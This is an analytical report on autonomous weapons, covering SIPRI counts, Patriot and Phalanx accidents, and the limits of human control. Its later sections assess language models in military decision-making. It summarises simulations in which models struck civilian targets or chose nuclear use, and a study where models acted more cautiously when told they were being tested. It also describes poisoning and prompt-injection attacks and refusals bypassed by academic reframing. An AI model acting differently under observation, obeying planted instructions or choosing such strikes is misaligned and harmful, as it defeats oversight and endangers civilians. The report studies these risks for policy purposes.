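SIPRI's appendix lists 48 weapons able to attack without approval: 19 air defences, 17 *active protection systems* (which shoot at missiles and rockets approaching a tank), nine loitering munitions and three sentry guns. Three of the 48 were still in development in 2017. Of the other 45, 40 were finished and five were cancelled. Thirty-four had at least one user, which is 85 per cent of the finished weapons, or 76 per cent if cancelled projects are counted. The other six finished weapons had no listed users. They include the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which South Korea had tried and then retired.

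The share of weapons that entered service varied by type. It was 17 of 18 air defences (94 per cent), 11 of 15 active protection systems (73 per cent) and four of nine loitering munitions (44 per cent). The figure for active protection is uncertain, because the text of the study says only eight models had entered service and six finished ones never did. With those numbers, the overall rate is 31 in 44, or 70 per cent.

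Weapons that search for their own targets did worst. If we count the Harpy family as one project and include the anti-ship Tomahawk, three of eight projects succeeded, and two of those three stayed in service.

| Projects counted | Successes | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four well-known weapons | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40–100% |
| SIPRI's finished weapons | 34 of 40 | 85% | 70–94% |
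| The same, with cancelled projects | 34 of 45 | 76% | 60–87% |
| Searching weapons that entered service | 3 of 8 | 38% | 9–76% |
| Searching weapons that stayed in service | 2 of 8 | 25% | 3–65% |

The interval shows which underlying rates could plausibly have produced each result. If each searching weapon had a 9 per cent chance of entering service, three or more out of eight would do so only about once in 40 times. If the chance were 76 per cent, a result of three or fewer would be about equally rare. Any rate between these two fits the evidence reasonably well, so eight projects are too few to show whether such a weapon is more likely to enter service or fail.

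Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the projects as a random and independent sample. Projects that share a manufacturer, a technology or a budget are likely to succeed or fail together. Published lists also miss cancelled projects, and only 11 of SIPRI's 381 entries (3 per cent) were cancelled. If there were one unrecorded failure for every known one among the 45 weapons, the success rate would fall from 76 to 61 per cent, and the rate for searching weapons would fall from 38 to 23 per cent.

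Including guided missiles would raise the estimate. Boulanin and Verbruggen list two finished missiles that search an area for a type of target, Britain's Brimstone and Norway's Naval Strike Missile. Militaries adopted both, so adding them gives five successes in ten. But Boulanin and Verbruggen call this part of their list unrepresentative, and it contains no cancelled missiles.

### Reasons for autonomy, and limits that loosened

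Armed forces have let weapons attack by themselves for four main reasons: speed, large numbers of incoming targets, jamming and a shortage of people. Phalanx had to react faster than a crew could, and Aegis and Patriot also had to deal with many missiles at once. Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage 36 targets at the same time.

Active protection systems have even less time. An assessment that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote found that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from within 10 metres of the vehicle, but both reaction times are too short for a person to approve the shot.

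The programmes of the 2020s rely more on the other two reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main drivers of autonomy. A shortage of people also makes autonomy attractive. Hammes wrote for the Atlantic Council that Ukraine had ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and trained 10,000 pilots, or 20 drones for each pilot. Most of those drones would last for only one attack, so the pilots did not need to fly them all at once. But Hammes argues that only autonomy would let an army use thousands at the same time.

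Each reason leaves a different role for a supervisor. A sailor beside a gun that reacts too fast for anyone to approve its shots can still switch it off after a mistake. A drone that attacks by itself because jamming has cut it off from its operator has no supervisor at that moment. An officer who directs 50 drones because there are too few pilots may have a working link to all of them but little attention for any one.

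Armed forces have limited these weapons by type of target, place, time and supervision. Some of the limits loosened with use:

- **Type of target:** The Harpy still attacks only radars. Drone software in Ukraine recognises many kinds of vehicle, and at least one manufacturer was reportedly testing software that singles out people.
- **Place:** Patriot took its rules for automatic fire from a weapon meant for the edge of space, and then applied them in air full of friendly aircraft.
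- **Time:** SIPRI lists a loitering time of two hours for the original Harpy and nine for the version of 2016. A longer search leaves more time for the situation on the ground to change after launch.
- **Supervision:** The Army advised Patriot crews against automatic mode in the 1980s, used it against Scuds in 1991 and treated it as normal by 2003.

But armed forces and manufacturers also tightened limits. The Air Force took away Patriot crews' freedom to fire after the second fatal mistake in 2003. IAI put an operator in control when it designed the Harop to attack more kinds of target, and buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards. Israel's Trophy active protection system reportedly shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if the link to its operator fails. Patriot's limits loosened after the Army believed the system had succeeded in combat, and tightened after it killed friendly aircrew.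 Auditors later rejected most of the successes claimed in 1991. Reported success is therefore a poor reason to relax a limit.

### Why some accidents may be normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. It concerns systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

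A system's complexity grows faster than its number of parts. Doubling the parts from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs that might interact from 45 to 190. A team can test every part and still miss a harmful combination, and tight coupling lets that combination do damage before anyone understands it. Safety devices can make matters worse because each one is another part that may interact with the rest.

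The second fatal Patriot mistake fits this theory well. Automatic mode and the standby order each made sense separately, but the officer who lifted the order apparently did not foresee what would happen. In 1991, a frigate's automatic gun fired at USS Missouri's chaff and hit the battleship while both ships' defences were working as designed.

Other cases fit poorly. A mine drifted away because its chain had rusted, which was a simple failure of one part. The crew of USS Vincennes misread a complex situation but had several minutes to correct the mistake. The American forces that struck the school in Minab had years to update their target list, so that process was not tightly coupled. A longer delay between selecting a target and firing would probably not have saved the children unless someone had used the time to check the target.

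Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. He calls accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent. If the chance of a fatal accident is 2 per cent a year, an accident is slightly more likely than not within 35 years. That risk may be acceptable for a gun that protects hundreds of sailors, but not for a weapon with little military use.

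Other researchers were more hopeful. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets close together on a crowded deck. They found that crews could run a complex, tightly coupled operation with few serious accidents if they trained constantly, checked each other's work and let even junior sailors stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

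Some evidence supports this view. The navy blamed the loss of its own jet in 2024 partly on crew members who did not challenge a bad decision, and Hawley blamed Patriot's mistakes on poor training. Yet by 2017 Hawley doubted that any training could keep people alert through long periods when nothing happens. Carrier crews practise their jobs at every launch and landing, but the supervisor of an automatic weapon may go years without facing a critical decision.

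### Did air defences lower the standard of human control?

Bode and Watts argue that the standard of acceptable human control fell over decades of using automated air defences, though no government openly proposed lowering it. Manufacturers automated these weapons through a series of upgrades that each seemed modest. Operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, often with too much information and too little time. Armed forces came to treat this as a proper human role, and other countries bought the same equipment.

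Five of the short-range systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. Bode and Watts doubt that an operator can think properly about an attack and stop it in that time.

One proposal sets three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the weapon chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must know enough about the situation around them, and must be able to question the software's conclusions. The Patriot crews of 2003 fell short on all three: they had not been told about the software's known errors, one crew had poor communications, and their units had taught them to trust the system.

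Even critics of autonomous weapons appear to accept automatic air defences. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they attack munitions, work within tight limits and let a person override them. The American directive similarly exempts supervised defences from senior review.

Showing that the standard has fallen is harder, because it requires evidence that the standard was once higher. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace automatic air defence to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and say that the operating principle has not changed since. Operators facing missiles that arrive within seconds may never have had much more control than they do now. Bode and Watts also concede that crews' rules for using these weapons are mostly secret. A system that can react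 in six seconds may spend nearly all its time in manual mode.

Technology can also give operators more control. The French company Thales added an infrared camera to its Crotale air defence system, and says the crew can use it to tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they can't do with radar. Thales is advertising its own product, but the upgrade is aimed at the problem Aegis had in 1988, when its radar could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

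The argument is weakest in its step from air defences to other weapons. Governments accept guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, but this doesn't commit them to accepting drones that hunt for people. The American directive still requires senior review of such drones. The claim would be stronger if officials had defended newer weapons by pointing to Phalanx or Patriot, but Bode and Watts offer little evidence that they did.

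### Lives saved, and errors per engagement

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people make terrible mistakes too. Deptula, a retired American air force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that software doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful. A drone can also watch a target for longer than a crewed aircraft, which leaves more time to identify it. He expects better target recognition and greater precision to reduce civilian deaths. Hammes adds that an army without autonomous weapons may lose more soldiers, or lose the war.

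The worst known mistakes with air defences give this reply some support. A captain's decision to fire killed 290 people on Iran Air 655. In July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 on board. Popular Science suggests that whoever fired it may have mistaken the airliner for a military transport. By comparison, Phalanx and Patriot are known to have killed two people while firing in automatic mode, an officer on USS Iwo Jima and the pilot of the F/A-18.

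That comparison does not prove that automatic fire is safer, because Phalanx has had few chances to hit an airliner. Its range is short, and crews may turn automatic mode off when friendly aircraft are nearby. The Tornado's loss belongs in neither group, because the crew approved the shot but relied on the software's mistake.

Active protection is a more direct example of lives saved. Israel lost far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks had Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006, and Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. The two wars differed in many other ways, so Trophy may not account for the whole drop in losses. The United States did early work on active protection but had not adopted it by 2017, partly because it worried about harming civilians and friendly troops nearby.

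Some of Deptula's evidence is about precision more than autonomy. While commanding the patrols over northern Iraq, Deptula had aircraft drop bombs without explosives on air defences that Iraq had placed near protected sites. This probably reduced the harm to civilians, but people still chose the targets. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. But a contact mine also meets that definition, and it can sink civilian ships as well as warships because it can't tell them apart.

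Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that target-recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly when the weather worsened or the surroundings became cluttered. The software has improved since 2017, but a low error rate on a clear test range is still weak evidence of how it will perform in a crowded city.

The fairest test would compare errors per engagement for people and machines in similar conditions. Patriot made two mistakes in 11 engagements in 2003, a rate of 18 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 52 per cent. The error rates of a good human crew and a very bad one could both fall within that range.

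A convincing comparison needs far more attacks. If a weapon attacks *n* times without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A tester would therefore need about 300 attacks without a mistake, in conditions like those of the war the weapon will be used in, to show that it makes fewer mistakes than a crew that errs once in 100 attacks. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the Harpy or Phalanx because the necessary figures are not public.

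## Where language models resemble earlier weapon software and where they differ

Phalanx applies the same three tests to every object its radar detects, so a few hundred trials without a mistake are good evidence of how it will behave. The same number of trials would be weaker evidence about a language model, because it has to interpret orders and scenes that its testers may not have imagined. The more this difference matters in practice, the less the older weapons' record applies to the programmes of 2026.

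### Too many inputs to test

If a tester divides an approaching object's distance, speed and direction into 100 steps each, there are a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. A 20-word order drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words has 10⁶⁰ possible combinations. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and each could arrive with a different picture from a drone's camera.

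Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can find out why. Engineers train a language model on examples instead, and nobody writes the rules it follows. It can do badly on inputs unlike its training examples without any sign of trouble. Maven's image recognition, also trained on examples, had this problem. It had learned from pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until developers added satellite pictures of that country.

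This contrast is right about the software, but it makes the older weapons sound more predictable than they were. Fixed rules also fail in situations their authors did not foresee. Patriot's software followed its criteria as written when it classified a British Tornado as a threat. Testing all million combinations on Phalanx would not have revealed that a friendly ship might be behind the target.

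After the Tornado's loss, however, investigators could point to the criteria that had failed, and programmers could narrow them. A language model has no such criteria to inspect. It can write out its reasoning, but *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers. An officer could read a convincing explanation and still not know why the software picked a particular boat. This changes more for engineers than for crews, because the Patriot crews of 2003 did not know their software's weaknesses either.

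### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

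The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these are not error rates for ordinary tasks. Models do better than people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 per cent of questions about which objects were closer together or farther to the left, compared with 87.2 per cent for people, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions.

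A small error rate still matters when software makes many judgements. Suppose an orchestrator guards a bay and has to judge whether each of 1,000 passing boats is hostile. If its errors are independent, they add up as follows:

| Accuracy per boat | Chance of judging 20 boats in a row correctly | Expected mistakes in 1,000 boats |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 30 |
| 99% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1 |

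If only ten of 1,000 boats are hostile, software that is 97 per cent accurate would mark about 30 harmless boats as hostile, along with the ten real enemies. Some mistakes would instead be missed enemies, and an officer might catch others.

Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 30 mistakes to about three if the errors were independent, but they often aren't. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person who is facing the camera but looking to one side. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered three times out of three that the person was looking towards the observer. If the model repeated ten of the 30 mistakes every time it was asked, about 11 would remain after the vote.

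*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between a model that gives the same answer when a question is repeated and one that gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. Software that follows a fixed rule gives the same answer to a repeated question by design, but language models often don't. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others.

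Some of this variation may have arisen because the researchers shuffled the answer options each time and ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether people would have been more consistent. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about crises but chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

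Details that should be irrelevant can also affect what a language model recommends. Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### Hostile inputs, updates and suppliers

Enemies have long tried to fool weapons' sensors with decoys such as chaff, which a Phalanx gun fired at in 1991. Trained software allows new kinds of deception. ARI describes how an enemy could tamper with the training data so that a model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another. An enemy could also alter the object itself. Researchers have made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on it.

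Language models can follow instructions in any text they read, a weakness that older weapons could not have. An enemy might hide an order in a radio message or paint one on a hull, and the model might follow it. A trick that works on one drone may also work on every other drone that runs the same model.

Commercial models change quickly. A 2025 study tested GPT-4o, and by November 2026 FlowBench was testing GPT-6 Astra. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a model makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 judgements, and must start again with each new version. The Army also had to retest Patriot when it wrote new software after 2003, but it decided when to make the change. A commercial supplier updates its models for all its customers, on its own schedule.

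In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) list ways a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders. It can build refusals into the model, change the model in an update, or withdraw it. Wei and Shu want governments to own the software around the model, which would set limits, keep records and require human approval. The armed forces could then freeze a version, return to an earlier one or switch suppliers.

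Their proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it. It would reduce dependence on any one company, but a replacement model might behave differently. In the nuclear crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

### Experiments on military decisions

Most published experiments put language models in the role of national leaders or military planners, not drone controllers. Planning is already a real use. Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that began in 2025, is developing software that uses language models to draft operations plans.

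*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models respect legal limits when they choose targets. In each simulation, one model played six countries in an air conflict over 14 turns. On every turn, each country picked up to three actions from a list of 30, which included talks, strikes on military bases, and strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations.

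| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian targets struck per run | Average dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, so attacks on them may be lawful. Strikes on civilian targets were harder to excuse, because the list described those targets plainly and the models did not have to identify them from images. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, about 1.4 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions that the six countries could take, but at least one such strike occurred in two-thirds of its runs.

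The small models that fit on a drone may do worse than large ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models mostly kept to the law of war, but small models meant for field devices broke it in almost 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models by storing each parameter in four bits. Drone makers have a strong reason to compress models this way, because it shrinks a 10-billion-parameter model, the size used on Scout AI's drones, from about 20 gigabytes to 5.

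In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that simple precautions can make models much less aggressive. They ran each set-up ten times, with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, cut the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks.

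Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They acknowledge that they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. Their result also suggests a risk, because if fewer than 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, other words may make it more aggressive.

Later experiments support this. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. One model then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often and two others about 4 points more often, but the other five did not change significantly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

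Deadlines may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 per cent of those without one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more extreme one.

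Language models may answer differently when told they are being tested, which makes test results harder to rely on. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war in each of 32 situations. Half the time, the question began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, the average answer fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing. The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it.

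If a model behaves better when it has a sign that someone is testing it, a good test result may not predict what it does in the field. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but this could be a problem whether or not they were. Phalanx doesn't have this problem, because its rules treat the same radar readings the same way on a test range and in a war.

### What simulations can and can't show

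The experiments are good evidence that models differ and that small changes in wording can change their choices. They can't be used to estimate how often a fielded system would attack the wrong target, because the models picked from short lists of actions and had no officers to overrule them. Many were public versions that armed forces might adapt before use, and some are already out of date.

Some scenarios were deliberately artificial. In the game used to compare Japanese and English, launching a nuclear weapon always won, and the other side could not retaliate. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, so these results are not forecasts of a nuclear war.

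A fielded system could be safer than the simulations suggest, because it would have a narrower task and people supervising it. It could also be more dangerous, since a drone may carry a small, compressed model and face an enemy trying to fool it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no one can currently verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. The same limitation applies to encouraging results, including those of Elbaum and Panter.

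### Could language models reduce harm?

Much of the case for language models comes from mistakes that people made without them. On USS Vincennes, for example, software that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar data could have alerted them that the airliner was climbing. A model could also repeat an order in different words before carrying it out, so that an officer could catch any misunderstanding, and summarise reports that a busy crew has no time to read.

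Some of these benefits don't require a language model. An ordinary program can compare two altitudes, or warn an officer that readying a launcher will make a Patriot battery fire. Language models have a clearer advantage in checks that involve reading, such as comparing a planned strike with written rules of engagement. Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, which suggests such checks could work.

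But a check helps only if people act on it, and before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly overrode the warnings they already had. A model might also misread an order, obey text planted by an enemy, or invent a fact that an officer then passes on. If the model is usually right, the crew may stop checking it, as the Patriot crews did.

These arguments don't establish whether the benefits outweigh the new mistakes. A fair test would put similar crews through the same simulated battles, give only some crews a language model, and count each group's wrongful attacks and missed threats.

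### Certification before purchase

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The supplier would have to show that the system met standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to provide a model card describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system had passed tests, its known failures and the uses it was unsuitable for.

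ARI argues for acting this early because, by the time a system is in the field, its design has largely determined how well people can oversee it. The history of Patriot supports the idea of a model card, since crews in 2003 could have learned from one about errors that tests had already found.

A certifier could use a test such as *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which has 519 questions based on American military rules, including the law of war and the rules of engagement. The test could identify models that get the rules wrong, but a model that answers correctly may still break the rules when it acts. A certifier would therefore also need to watch what the model does in simulated missions. The experiments described above suggest repeating each mission, rewording the orders, adding hostile inputs and removing any hint that a test is under way.

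A certificate would also have to name the exact version of the model and lapse when the supplier changed it. That would slow purchases and could leave soldiers with an older model while a better one waited for approval. However, testing software is much cheaper than firing missiles. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, while the record of American Patriot batteries in the 2003 war contains only 11 engagements. A certifier could rerun a large set of simulated missions for every new version and save live trials for versions that passed.

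ARI also proposes that the law require at least five seconds for a person to consider each lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, and defences that must react faster would be exempt. The figure is based partly on research into how quickly drivers in automated cars become aware of their surroundings, which is fairly weak support for a rule about weapons. Five seconds might have prevented the Patriot launch at the F/A-18, if someone had realised what was about to happen. It would have made no difference on the Vincennes, whose crew already had minutes to decide. A drone that had lost its radio link would need a waiver, because nobody could use the five seconds to stop it.

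### Which parts of the record carry over

The older weapons' accident rates are a poor guide to how often language models will fail. Patriot's error rate in 2003, for example, is no evidence of how often a model misunderstands an order. An orchestrator's error rate could be much higher or much lower.

Mistakes in how people use software are more likely to recur with language models. The Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their software, for example, did not depend on the software using if-then rules. The record gives us good reason to expect such mistakes, but we can't use it to estimate how often they will happen.

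Armed forces still have the same reasons for wanting autonomy, so the pressure to adopt it should be almost unchanged. Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". ARI warns that limits become harder to add once a programme has supporters and units depend on it. Commercial language models may even enter service more often than earlier searching weapons did, because companies have already paid to develop them for other customers, whereas LOCAAS became much more expensive during development.

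Limits may also loosen faster than they did before. The Army took almost two decades to go from advising against Patriot's automatic mode to treating it as normal. With a language model, an officer might loosen a limit by rewriting a sentence. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as an academic game. A change in wording is also harder for outsiders to notice than new equipment. But armed forces would probably tighten the limits quickly if a language model killed their own troops, as happened with Patriot.

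Rules came late for earlier autonomous weapons, but this is only partly true for weapons that use language models. Some older weapons went decades without any general rule, while the American directive already applies to any weapon that selects its own targets, including one that uses a language model. But the directive does not set a standard for how consistently a model must interpret orders, and it mostly leaves out software that only recommends targets. Rules on those points could still come years after the software.
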